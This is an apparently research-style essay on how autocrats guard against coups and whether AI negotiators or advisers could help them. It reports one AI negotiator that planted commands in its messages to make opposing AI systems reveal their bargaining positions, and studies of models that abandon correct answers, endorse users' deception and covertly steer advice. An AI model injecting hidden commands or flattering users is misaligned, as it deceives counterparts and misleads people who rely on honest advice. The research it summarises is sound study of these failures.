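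Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, asks why rulers purge officers when a purge can provoke a coup. In Sudduth's model, officers who see a purge begin compare their chance of a successful coup now with their chance later, once the purge has weakened them. Suppose a coup has a 20 per cent chance now and, without a purge, would have a 40 per cent chance next year. If the purge reduces next year's chance to 30 per cent, the officers still do better to wait. But if their chance is already 40 per cent and the purge would reduce it to 30, they do better to act at once. The model therefore predicts that rulers purge when coups are temporarily unlikely to succeed, although they would seem to need purges most when the danger is high.

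Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 countries from 1969 to 2003. They carried out purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. The odds of a purge were about 7 to 10 per cent lower when a ruler's estimated risk of removal by coup was one percentage point above his country's usual level. Rulers who had come to power in a coup were especially likely to purge in their first few years, when another coup was less likely to remove them.

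This evidence is about when rulers purge, not whether purges keep them in power. In the same data, rulers who purged were not significantly more or less likely to lose power in a coup. This doesn't show that purges are harmless, because if rulers purge when it is safe, the data will understate how risky the same purges would have been at other times.

A failed coup seems to be one of the moments when dictators choose to replace ministers. Laure Bokobza and four colleagues followed the careers of more than 23,000 cabinet members in dictatorships from 1966 to 2016 (summarised in *The Morning After*, JOP Blog). In the year after a failed coup, rulers replaced an extra 8 to 11 per cent of the cabinet. Defence ministers, foreign ministers and vice presidents were most at risk, especially if they were new to the post or came from outside the ruler's party. Loyal veterans in minor posts were no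 more likely to lose their jobs than in other years.

Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reran the analysis with different statistical methods and judged the results robust, with two exceptions. The effect of failed coups lost statistical significance when they added measures of counterbalancing to the version with the most controls. They also ran the analysis with an estimate of coup risk instead of failed coups. Rulers still replaced more ministers when the risk was high for their country, but not clearly so in comparisons between different years of the same leader's rule.

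The first of those comparisons seems to contradict Sudduth, who found fewer purges of officers when coup risk was high. The findings may differ because ministers are less dangerous to dismiss than officers, or because Oswald and colleagues estimated risk mainly from past coups, so their high-risk years include many in which a ruler had just defeated one. An adviser could cite research to tell a ruler either that autocrats in danger purge more or that they purge less.

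### Parties, legislatures and army budgets

Rulers can also try to give their supporters fewer reasons to plot. A ruling party or a legislature lets powerful people meet regularly, find out what the ruler is doing and object together if he breaks his promises. Several political scientists have argued that this makes coups less likely.

In *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, Kim and Sudduth examined 310 coup attempts in 118 autocracies from 1946 to 2010 and found that the benefit of parties and legislatures depends on the kind of coup. In 117 of the attempts, the plotters wanted to replace the leader but keep the regime. The yearly chance of such an attempt was 3.9 per cent without a party that supported the regime and 1.9 per cent with one. In the other 193 attempts (62 per cent), the plotters wanted to overthrow the whole regime, and parties and legislatures had no meaningful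 effect on the chance of these.

However, they counted an institution's effect as "meaningful" only if it reduced the chance of a regime-changing attempt by about 80 per cent, so even halving the chance would not have qualified. Their estimate for parties is compatible with a range from about 45 per cent lower odds to 20 per cent higher. The finding that parties do nothing against this larger group of coups is therefore less certain than it sounds.

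Selection is a problem here too. Kim and Sudduth argue that if dictators create parties when they feel threatened, the true protective effect is probably larger than it looks. But if secure dictators find it easier to create parties, the true effect is smaller. Kim and Sudduth got similar results when they matched regimes on wealth, growth, population and history of coups, but matching can't account for unmeasured differences, such as how firmly the ruler controlled the army.

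The estimates also vary greatly in size. In Sudduth's 2016 data, the odds of removal by coup were about 90 per cent lower where the regime had at least one party, while in Kim and Sudduth's data the odds of any coup attempt were only about 30 per cent lower. The two studies cover different periods, define parties differently and count different outcomes, so both figures could be right, and a ruler who asked how much safer a party would make him could be given either one.

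The evidence that larger military budgets prevent coups is weaker. The usual argument is that well-funded officers have fewer grievances. In Sudduth's 2016 data, a military budget twice as large was associated with 7 to 9 per cent lower odds of removal by coup. But the analysis uses total budgets and does not control for population, so part of the difference may be because large countries have fewer successful coups.

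### Does an heir protect a ruler?

In 1952, the political scientist John Herz described the danger of naming a successor. The heir attracts allies and resources, and can expect to rule longer if the ruler goes sooner. The heir may also lose his position if he waits.

More recent research has mostly concluded that heirs protect rulers. If powerful people know who will take over, they have less reason to remove an ageing ruler before he dies and leaves them in danger. A rival must also defeat the heir, who would rather wait and inherit power. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found that European monarchs were less likely to lose the throne violently if their eldest sons stood to inherit it. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found fewer coup attempts in modern dictatorships with succession rules.

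If naming an heir protects a ruler, the rulers in most danger should be the most eager to name one. Anne Meng, a leading researcher on succession, argues that a leader who is secure and expects a smooth succession "has no reason to create succession policies".

Sharman's working paper *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (2023), which quotes Meng, argues the opposite. A secure ruler can use the post of designated successor to reward an important ally, because he controls the army well enough to stop the ally from overthrowing him. An insecure ruler can't, and he also has to worry that ambitious people he passed over may see a coup as their only route to power.

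Sharman estimated the yearly risk of a successful coup in 103 autocracies from 1961 to 2006, using 23 facts such as national income and the leader's age. The model had an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing each country with itself over time, Sharman found that when the estimated risk was 10 percentage points higher, the country was 3.8 to 5.5 percentage points less likely to have a vice president. The average likelihood was 20 per cent.

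If Sharman is right, the earlier studies may have found fewer coups under rulers with heirs because those rulers were safer to begin with. Suppose the yearly risk of a coup is 2 per cent for rulers who have named an heir and 5 per cent for those who haven't. These invented figures fit both theories:

| Theory | Rulers with an heir: actual risk | The same rulers without one | Rulers with no heir: actual risk | The same rulers with one |
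|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heirs protect every ruler | 2% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Heirs help only secure rulers | 2% | 3% | 5% | 8% |

The actual risks are the same in both rows, and nobody can observe the hypothetical ones. But the two theories imply opposite advice for an insecure ruler with no heir. Naming an heir would cut his risk by more than half under the first theory but raise it from 5 to 8 per cent under the second.

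Sharman's evidence doesn't settle whether insecure rulers avoid naming an heir. Countries at high risk of a coup may lack vice presidents because earlier coups abolished the office. In El Salvador, one of Sharman's examples, the estimated risk rose from almost nothing in 1975 to 45 per cent in 1980. The country had no vice president for nearly all of 1980 because the officers who seized power in October 1979 had suspended the office. If other juntas did the same, high risk and a missing vice president would go together even if no insecure ruler had decided against naming an heir. The result can't simply reflect vice presidents preventing coups, because the risk estimates don't use the presence of a vice president. Coup risk also explains only about 1 per cent of the changes over time in whether a country had a vice president, so rulers' decisions depend on much else.

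Robert Mugabe's career in Zimbabwe partly supports both sides. He created the vice presidency in 1987, at the height of his power, as Sharman's theory predicts. A second vice presidency was added in 1990 and went to leaders of a party he had absorbed by force. He later played rival candidates for the succession against each other. In 2017 he dismissed his vice president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, to clear the way for his wife, Grace, and the army sided with Mnangagwa and removed Mugabe. Mnangagwa did become a danger to Mugabe, but only after he lost the prospect of succeeding him, which had given him a reason to wait.

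In Mexico, by contrast, uncertainty about the heir seems to have helped. Presidents chose their successors from the cabinet, and power passed peacefully 11 times between 1934 and 2000. Each president appeared to be considering three or four ministers until late in his term, which left the losers little time to organise. But Mexican presidents, unlike most autocrats, left office after a fixed six years, so an ambitious minister knew roughly how long he would have to wait.

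### The costs

Coup-proofing can protect a ruler from his officers while exposing him to other dangers. De Bruin found that coup attempts are more likely to turn into civil wars when there is an armed counterweight to the army. The Strategy Bridge cites her example of the Dominican Republic, where the 1963 coup was bloodless but the 1965 coup led to civil war.

Coup-proofing may also help rebels from outside the regime. Powell (2017) studied authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 and found that heavily coup-proofed ones had a considerably higher risk of civil war, but only when the risk of a coup was also high. He suggests that many of these regimes had capable, well-armed units but hesitated to send them against rebels because they needed those units to guard against a coup. Purges, however, may reduce unrest. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that removing powerful officers can discourage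 opponents by showing that the regime is able to do it.

Armies often fight less well after a ruler has divided them or removed their best commanders. Sudduth (2026) adds in *Double-Edged Swords* that a leader who dismisses his top generals may be removing an obstacle to war, or may be weakening the force he would need to win it. Government suffers as well, because rulers face a trade-off between loyalty and competence. After a failed coup, the ministers most likely to keep their jobs are those the ruler trusts, whether or not they are competent.

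De Bruin argues that bringing former rebels into the state through a peace agreement can make coups more likely, because established elites fear losing status and the former rebels gain resources they could use to stage one themselves. Hamilton College, where she teaches, cites Burundi in 2001 and Guinea-Bissau in 1999 as examples.

A ruler who cares only about his own survival might accept all these drawbacks, but a civil war or a defeat abroad can also end his rule. A study that counts only coups will therefore overstate how much safer these measures make him.

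### What AI advice could add

The research is public, so a ruler's staff could already read it or hire someone who has. Rulers also learn from one another. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, found that from 1976 to 2005 countries that had experienced coups tended to follow one another's counterbalancing. They didn't follow non-democracies in general, which suggests rulers paid attention to states with similar problems.

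Rulers have good reason to copy others instead of experimenting. Böhmelt and colleagues cite a study of West African leaders from 1960 to 2004 in which 19 per cent were killed, 23 per cent went into exile and 29 per cent were arrested, either when they lost power or later. Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell write in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* that vulnerable leaders watch coups abroad to learn how to prevent them at home. After army officers overthrew Egypt's king in 1952, the governments of Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered several plots inspired by that coup, though American and British help also kept those monarchies in power.

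A ruler who copies his neighbours may adopt a measure that seemed to work only because the rulers who took it were already safe. An AI system could point this out, but it might just as easily repeat the most common view. Far more published works claim that heirs protect rulers than dispute it. A model trained on this research could therefore give a ruler in serious danger confident advice that, if Sharman is right, would increase his risk.

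Advice could be more useful if success depends mostly on timing. Obote and Sharif followed a common practice when they moved against their commanders, but they misjudged how their armies would react. Better judgement at those moments might have kept them in office.

Many rulers already seem to judge timing fairly well. The purges in Sudduth's study tended to come when the risk was low, even though they all took place more than a decade before the study was published. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Kyzym (2025) compared autocracies before and after failed coups with autocracies that had none, and found that rulers moderately increased counterbalancing after surviving an attempt. These rulers apparently recognised an opportunity without help from political scientists or AI. Advice would most help the minority who misjudge timing.

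Those rulers would need facts that no study of 100 countries contains. Sharif's decision, for example, depended on whether Pakistani officers would obey a new army chief. General findings can also mislead in a single case. In the IMF's forecasting model, a recent coup is a sign of danger, while Sudduth found that rulers who had just taken power in a coup were less likely than other new rulers to be overthrown in another. Both findings can be true on average, but they would give a general who had just taken power very different impressions of how safe he was.

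Sometimes a ruler knows what would lower his risk of a coup but is unwilling to do it. In Kim and Sudduth's data, the odds of a coup by a dictator's own allies were about 75 per cent lower when the ruling party's leadership was independent of him. But an independent party can also refuse him what he wants. Kroeger (2018) found in *Dominant Party Rule, Elections, and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies* that leaders of dominant parties could not reshuffle their ministers as freely as other African autocrats. A dictator who keeps his party weak probably understands this trade-off already, and an AI adviser that explained it would not make him more willing to accept it.

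## Whether AI negotiation tools could hold a ruling coalition together

A ruler who can't tell which of his generals is dangerous might do better to offer all of them a deal they would rather keep than break. In experiments, AI systems have become quite good at finding deals that both sides prefer. But most ruling coalitions already have a deal of some kind, and their harder problem is that members can't trust one another to keep it.

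### Why allies doubt a ruler's promises

A sitting ruler has the same commitment problem as a rival who promises places in a new coalition. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, explain that when an ally helps a ruler defeat a rival, the ruler becomes more secure and has less reason to reward the ally. An ally who foresees this may not help.

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who shares power with his allies but can use his position to take more than his share. The allies see only imperfect signs of what he is doing and can punish him only by rebelling. A rebellion may fail and get them killed, so they are unlikely to start one over a single doubtful appointment. A contested autocrat can therefore become an established one through a series of small power grabs.

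An example with invented numbers shows when a promise is believable. A ruler collects 100 million a year, keeps 60 million and has promised his allies the other 40 million. In any year he could break the promise and keep the full 100 million, for a one-time gain of 40 million. If the allies notice and remove him, he loses his 60 million in every later year. Otherwise, the old arrangement continues.

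The value he places on those later years depends on his patience. They are worth 540 million to a ruler who values money next year at 90 per cent of money now, but only 60 million to one who values it at 50 per cent, perhaps because he is ill.

| Ruler | Chance that allies notice and remove him | Gain from cheating | Expected loss | Does he keep his promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 50% | 40 million | 270 million | Yes |
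| Patient | 5% | 40 million | 27 million | No |
| Impatient | 50% | 40 million | 30 million | No |
| Impatient | 5% | 40 million | 3 million | No |

The patient ruler keeps his word if the chance of removal is above about 7 per cent, while the impatient one does so only if it is above 67 per cent. A more generous offer makes the promise less believable, because the ruler gains more by breaking it and loses less if he falls. If he promised 60 million and kept 40 million, even a patient ruler would keep his word only if the chance of removal were above about 17 per cent. Negotiating better terms for the allies is therefore not enough to win their trust.

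In Svolik's model, the ruler takes power as well as money. If one successful power grab cut the chance of removal from 50 to 5 per cent, the patient ruler would move from the first row of the table to the second, and his allies would no longer have a reason to believe him.

### What a council adds

Allies may also not know how much there is to share. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model a ruler who sees the year's revenue and reports it to allies who can't see it. In a bad year there is nothing to share, but a ruler who keeps all the money in a good year will also report a bad one. To deter him from lying, the allies have to consider rebelling whenever he reports a bad year, even when he is telling the truth.

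Boix and Svolik work out how patient a ruler must be for such a bargain to hold. Write s for the allies' share of revenue in a good year, π for the chance of a good year and φ for the chance that a rebellion succeeds. As in the selectorate formula, δ is the value of a payment next year relative to the same payment now. Without any institution that shows the allies the accounts, the ruler keeps the bargain if

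δ ≥ s / (s + φ × (π − s)).

If a council, party or legislature reveals the true revenue every year, he keeps it if

δ ≥ s / (s + π × φ × (1 − s)).

Suppose the allies get half the revenue, six years in ten are good, and a rebellion succeeds half the time. Allies can then trust a ruler without a council only if his patience, δ, is at least 0.91, whereas 0.77 is enough with one. The council also prevents rebellions against an honest ruler. Without it, he has a 20 per cent chance of losing power each year, because four years in ten are bad, each bad year triggers a rebellion, and half of those rebellions succeed.

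But the council works only while its members can still remove the ruler. Boix and Svolik's main illustration is the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee. Its formal rules hardly changed after Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938, but by then he was too strong for his colleagues to overthrow. He chose the members of the small group that really governed, which often met late at night and kept no records. Between 1950 and 1952, when his health was failing and he was often away from Moscow, his colleagues met without him about 40 times a year, with regular agendas and clear rules on membership.

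### Why a ruler may want supporters who can remove him

Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that an autocrat can gain from accepting a body that could bring him down, because people have more reason to believe him if they can punish him for cheating.

In Myerson's model, a leader needs captains to fight for him whenever a challenger appears. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so if he cheats one, the others don't find out. Under a weak court, the captains meet and tell each other how he has treated them, and if he cheats any of them, they all refuse to fight for him next time. Under a strong court, the captains depose him as soon as he cheats one of them.

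In Myerson's numerical example, taking the model's unit of time as a year, the state yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each rival brings 30 captains. A leader who also wants 30 captains must pay them 2.5 a year each, or 75 in total, to make fighting worthwhile for them. Keeping this promise for as long as he rules is worth 100 to him. But if he stopped paying everyone, he could keep the full 90 a year until the next challenger came, which is worth 360.

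A weak court can't prevent this, because it punishes him only when the next challenger arrives. The captains can work this out, so none of them joins him. With a strong court, he would lose power as soon as he cheated. He gains nothing by cheating, so the captains believe his promise and he gets his 30. In the same example, an absolute leader can't recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 12 captains. The limit is about 16 for a leader with a weak court and 38 for one with a strong court.

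Gehlbach and colleagues simplify Myerson's argument to a ruler with two supporters, and find that institutions such as a court help only rulers of middling strength. A very weak ruler needs both supporters so badly that they can believe his promises without a court. A very strong ruler would probably survive with only one supporter, so each supports him however he has treated the other.

The theorists disagree about why the threat of punishment works. In Myerson's model, captains abandon a leader largely because each expects the others to. Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations decide whether people join a rebellion when the stakes are so high, and put more weight on who holds power and what the ruler pays. Meng also emphasises power, arguing in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they strengthen his potential challengers by giving other members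 of the elite access to the state.

An AI system that told all the allies what the ruler had done could supply some of what Myerson's captains need. But it could not give the allies regiments or ministries, so if Meng is right, it would do much less to hold the coalition together.

### What AI negotiators can do

Meta's CICERO was the first AI system to negotiate well with people in a game of shifting alliances. It played Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of Europe before the First World War. They make deals in private messages, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing stops them from breaking their word. CICERO used a planning program to predict what each player would do and choose its own moves, then a language model trained on messages from earlier games to write messages that fit the plan. Meta's researchers reported in *Science* in November 2022 that over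 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once.

CICERO is still among the most relevant precedents, because Diplomacy players, like members of a ruling coalition, have no court to enforce their agreements. But the players can see the whole board, so they can usually spot a broken promise about troop movements within a turn. An autocrat's allies can't detect broken promises as easily. The players were also anonymous and had only a game to lose. The league result doesn't separate CICERO's skill at negotiating from its skill at planning moves.

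Later language models could negotiate without a special planning program. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run by MIT researchers in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The negotiators all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and each faced every other one, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. Entrants competed for public recognition, a training course and free conference admission.

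Friendly negotiators reached agreement more often but got less from the agreements they reached than colder negotiators did, while assertive ones got more. The negotiator that took the most for itself planted commands in its messages that made opposing AI systems reveal their bargaining positions. Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4 per cent. The best all-round negotiator analysed both sides' priorities at length before negotiating. It reached agreement 81 per cent of the time and did well for itself while leaving its opponents satisfied.

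These were single encounters, so the negotiator that tricked its opponents never had to face them again. A ruler would still have to deal with a cabinet minister who found out that the ruler's AI had tricked him.

A newer experiment, reported in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), used AI as a neutral go-between. The 344 participants bargained in pairs over the sale of a web address. In one group, after a pair made a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised version, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both accepted 87 per cent of the time. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those without the go-between.

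The AI rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that people almost never thought of themselves. Earlier software had done much worse at improving finished deals. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of the 163 pairs whose deals left room for improvement improved them. With that software, people had to reopen the bargaining themselves, whereas GPT-4.1 asked about their interests in ordinary conversation and wrote the new deal for them.

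The participants earned a bonus based on how good the final deal was for them, and were told that they were not competing with each other for it. In a ruling coalition, by contrast, one general's gain can be another's loss even if nobody takes anything from him. If the ruler gives the commander of the guard a second brigade, the commander of the army is less safe.

### Deals that somebody enforces

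In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, the software enforced the agreed deal, so participants deciding what to accept did not have to consider whether the other person would deliver.

Another 2026 experiment, *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues), looked directly at whether players keep their promises. Two copies of the same model had to cross a small board of red and blue squares. Each used coloured chips to move, and often needed chips that only the other had. In one version, a player could promise chips for some of its partner's later moves and then refuse to provide them. In others, the players first negotiated a contract that the game enforced automatically. Under one kind of contract, a player immediately scored zero if it couldn't hand over a chip it had promised.

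Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards of a game in which players could lose only points, and found that contracts could make cooperation more successful than ordinary trading did. The models performed poorly on boards where one player could finish alone while the other needed help, a situation closer to that of a strong ruler and a dependent ally.

The experiment supports the political scientists' view that enforcement matters, but it doesn't show how an autocrat could secure it. The game itself enforced contracts by moving the chips and deducting the points. An AI could draft an equally clear contract between a ruler and his generals, but if the ruler refused to pay, the generals would still have to choose between accepting the loss and rebelling.

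Laboratory negotiators often know more than the members of a real coalition do. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) set up 2,160 negotiations over supply contracts among nine models and varied how patient the two sides were. The instructions gave the models all the rules and numbers they needed to work out a good strategy, but not the strategy itself. In the example of the ruler who owes his allies 40 million, his promise is worth something only if he is patient. His allies can only guess how patient he is, and an impatient ruler has reason to pretend to be patient.

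Most of these experiments used models well behind the best ones of late 2026, and newer models would probably find better deals. Better deals would help a ruler whose allies are unhappy with their terms, but would do little for one whose allies like the terms and don't believe he will keep to them.

### Divisions that allies would accept

Even without enforcement, AI might help a ruler find a division of posts and money that nobody wants to overturn. Allies value posts differently, and one general may care most about a command near his home province while another wants a budget. A mediator who knew this could make both better off without taking anything from the ruler, much as the AI in Yang and Nyarko's experiment added terms that suited both buyer and seller.

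To find such exchanges, the mediator needs honest answers. Yang and Nyarko explain why people may give them after making a deal. A buyer who urgently needs a web address hides her deadline while they are negotiating the price, because the seller could use it to charge more. She can safely reveal the deadline once the price is fixed. They cite an auction experiment in which suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred. When asked before the auction, 42 per cent of bidders recommended that location, compared with 94 per cent of winners asked afterwards.

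A dictator can reopen any deal when he feels strong enough, so what an ally reveals today may still hurt that ally next year. A general who admits that he cares only about one command has told the ruler what to threaten. He would therefore have good reason to be as guarded with an AI mediator as he is with everyone else.

Some coalitions hold together even though their members don't trust each other. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which members of a coalition can expel others whenever they have more power than those they expel. In a coalition of three men with power of 3, 4 and 5, any two could expel the third and take his share, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker man therefore refuses to join in, and all three stay.

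An AI system could search for stable arrangements of this kind among many more people than a ruler could keep track of. But the search would depend on estimates of each person's power, which nobody can measure precisely. An adviser who estimated the third man's power at 5 when it was really 8 would tell the ruler that the coalition was safe, even though the third man could expel the other two by himself.

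### A record that both sides could trust

AI might be more useful for doing part of a council's work. It could read the state's accounts every month and give every ally the same figures for revenue and for what each ally had received. In the numerical version of Boix and Svolik's model, reliable information about revenue lowered the patience a ruler needed from 0.91 to 0.77. Such information would also protect an honest ruler in a bad year, because his allies could check that revenue had fallen.

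To hold a ruling coalition together, an AI negotiation tool would need records of all the money, including any the ruler kept in accounts abroad. The allies would also have to believe that nobody had altered the records. Each ally could run his own copy of the tool on the same files and compare results with the others, which would make it harder to give one of them altered figures. Comparing results would not help if the ruler had falsified the files before anybody received them.

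Accurate figures still provide no way to punish anyone. In *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni argues that a dictator can make believable promises through a ruling party if it effectively controls access to political posts and its members expect it to last. Software that reports on payments doesn't control any posts, and the ruler could switch it off. But a missing monthly report might at least serve as a warning. Myerson notes that in a prince's court, when even one courtier is unexpectedly absent, the others can infer that something is wrong.

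A ruler would probably accept such a system most readily when he needed support. In Myerson's example, a leader about to face a challenger wants 30 captains, but in peacetime he prefers to pay only about 23. If rulers behave like this, they may adopt a trustworthy record in a crisis and try to get around it afterwards. Allies who already used the record to exercise power of their own, for instance to approve budgets, would be better able to object.

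### When only the ruler controls the tool

The easiest system for a ruler to set up is one that only he controls. It could negotiate with each ally separately, keep a record of everything they said, and perhaps work out the least each would accept. This could save him money, but it would bring him closer to Myerson's absolute leader, whose captains don't know how he treats the others. An ally who got a surprisingly good offer might reasonably wonder what the others had been offered, and whether the ruler meant to keep any of those promises.

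The same system might help the ruler foresee rebellions, which would also make his promises less believable because his allies would have less power to punish him for breaking them. In the example based on Boix and Svolik's model, a rebellion succeeded half the time. If better forecasting reduced this to one time in five, the patience the ruler needed would rise from 0.77 to 0.89 even with a council, and from 0.91 to 0.96 without one.

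Lower trust doesn't always shorten a ruler's time in office. If an AI negotiation tool made him strong enough, his allies might support him anyway, as they do in Gehlbach and colleagues' version of the model. He is in most danger while he is growing stronger but his allies still think they can remove him. In 1957, leading members of the Politburo tried to unseat Nikita Khrushchev, partly because they suspected that he was preparing to get rid of several of them, but he survived.

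## Whether rulers would get honest advice and follow it

The argument that AI could replace a disloyal vizier assumes that the AI would tell the ruler the truth and that he would act on it. Autocrats have long paid experts for frank advice, and the Gulf monarchies have done so on a huge scale, so we can look at whether their rulers got honest advice and followed it.

### Paid experts in the Gulf

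*Adviser to The King* (Jones 2018, *World Politics*) tested two common beliefs about experts who advise autocrats: that they make decisions more rational, and that they make the public more willing to accept them. During 19 months of fieldwork between 2009 and 2017, Jones interviewed more than 65 people and watched advisers and members of ruling families together at palace events. Most of the advisers worked on education reform, and others on city planning, infrastructure or the economy.

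At first, many of the advisers spoke frankly. They collected data that nobody had put together before, and told rulers about overstaffed ministries and poorly qualified teachers. Tony Blair Associates wrote a report for the emir of Kuwait that one consultant called "scathing", and an early McKinsey report on Bahrain's schools was thorough enough to embarrass the government. The public soon forgot both reports.

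Advisers became less frank as they learned how easily they could lose their jobs. When a curriculum expert in the United Arab Emirates asked why her contract had ended, her boss told her only that "someone" had wanted her visa revoked. Advisers also took the blame for rulers' decisions. In Qatar, an adviser from RAND presented options for the schools and the leadership chose among them, but when things went wrong, people called it the "RAND reform". A consultant in Saudi Arabia said that experts give their opinion on the first day, hear that the ruler wants something else, and then keep quiet because somebody would gladly replace them.

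Few of them lied outright. They stated their real view once and didn't defend it, or mentioned a worrying trend in the middle of a cheerful presentation. But one former consultant in Abu Dhabi admitted that he once "made up some performance indicators".

This made rulers overconfident. An adviser in the Emirates planned to reform all the country's schools in seven years. While he was on holiday, the education minister cut this to five, and soon afterwards the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, cut it to three. The adviser had misgivings but went along. When another expert warned an audience of ruling elites that no country had reformed its schools without a lot of time and commitment, they replied enthusiastically that they would be the first.

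When reforms failed, rulers tended to blame the particular experts and hire new ones. In Bahrain, for example, PricewaterhouseCoopers replaced McKinsey and made some of the same recommendations.

Jones couldn't compare these reforms with identical ones carried out without experts, and she acknowledges that advisers had a reason to make themselves look effective. She also thinks rulers of poorer countries may be less prone to this kind of overconfidence, because they can't afford it.

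### What Kuwaiti students thought of the experts

To test whether experts increase public support, Jones showed students at two Kuwaiti universities invented news stories about a government reform:

| Students | What differed between the stories | Effect on support for the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 281 women | Whether international experts had helped | 5 points lower with experts |
| 200 women | Whether the experts were Kuwaiti, American or Chinese | 8 points lower with Americans than with either of the others |
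| 167 men | Whether the experts had arrived the day before or lived in Kuwait for ten years | More than 20 points lower with new arrivals |

In the first experiment, students who read about experts also expressed less patriotism. They remained less supportive after reading that a similar project had failed in the Emirates. But they were more optimistic about scientific progress and predicted that Kuwaitis would win more Nobel prizes.

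In the second experiment, students were more confident of success with Chinese experts than with Kuwaiti ones, which suggests that they didn't simply dislike foreigners. Jones suspects they were tired of experts from the usual countries. The third experiment points to a dilemma for rulers, because the public trusted experts most after the experts had spent years in the country, by which time many had stopped being frank.

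Neither the fieldwork nor the experiments measured whether experts helped rulers stay in power. A five-point drop in students' support for a reform is unlikely to bring down a monarch, and the experts did not advise on how to handle generals. But if advisers hesitate to tell a ruler that his school timetable is unrealistic, they will probably find it even harder to tell him that his brother is plotting against him.

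### Which pressures an AI adviser escapes

An AI adviser would escape several of these pressures. Nobody can deport or imprison it, and it has no career to protect. If it doesn't remember earlier conversations, it may also remain like a consultant on the first day, when Jones's advisers were most candid.

Competitive pressure to please the ruler is harder to escape, because the company that sells the system can lose the contract and a ruler who dislikes an answer can ask another model within seconds. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Joanna Bryson (2026), who studies the governance of AI, says that on harder questions she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but a ruler could also keep asking models until one agreed with him.

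The model may also have learned during training to tell users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model could give a ruler the same bad advice as a frightened consultant, even without fearing him.

### How much language models flatter

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes three ways researchers measure sycophancy. One is to object to a model's correct answers and count how often it switches to a wrong one. Another is to state an opinion about politics or philosophy and see whether the model agrees. The third is to ask for personal advice and see whether the model protects the user's self-image at the expense of good advice.

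*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) collects results from earlier studies. In one, models switched from their first answer to the user's in 58.2 per cent of cases. This test closely resembles the bargaining over the seven-year school plan. In another study, models agreed with false claims 63.7 per cent of the time on average, and in a third, some models matched their answers to the user's views in more than 90 per cent of cases. These figures come from different tests, and models now in use may do better. A count of changed answers can also include corrections of wrong ones.

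The research on personal advice is more relevant to a ruler who has quarrelled with a powerful supporter. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models approved of what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did, even when it involved deception or illegality. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people were less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict after a single conversation with a sycophantic AI. According to the 2025 preprint, they also became more convinced that they were right and trusted the sycophantic models more. A ruler who has humiliated his defence minister may need to be told to make peace, but these results suggest that an AI might encourage him to continue the quarrel.

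AI models may flatter a ruler about as much as they flatter anyone else, whereas human advisers flatter him because he is powerful. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models tended to agree with a user's wrong opinion whatever expertise the user claimed. They agreed much less often when the question presented the opinion as someone else's. But status did matter in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), where describing one of two equally capable models as having higher status changed how readily each deferred to the other. Real differences in ability had a larger effect.

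Sycophantic advice can still be useful. In an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that advice from a measurably sycophantic model, on average, brought people's decisions closer together and made them more accurate where there was a correct answer, because the useful information in the advice outweighed the flattery. They also found little evidence that users' choices or competition between companies would make sycophancy more harmful.

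This is the best evidence that a ruler could benefit from an imperfectly honest AI. It applies most clearly to subjects on which the AI knows more than he does, such as what usually follows a purge. The AI knows much less about whether a particular general is loyal, so its information is less likely to outweigh the harm from its flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann also caution that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake, and rulers are rarely impartial when judging who is betraying them. The advice in their experiment also made people more confident in their choices, which would be dangerous for a ruler who had chosen wrongly.

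Companies can make their models less sycophantic. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) mentions that OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and later added a training signal against sycophancy. But a model that doesn't flatter its users isn't necessarily impartial. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions.

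### Honest reasoning from false reports

Even an AI adviser that never flattered the ruler could mislead him if it received false information. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those figures while people starved. An honest adviser who believed the reports would have concluded that there was plenty of grain for the state to take.

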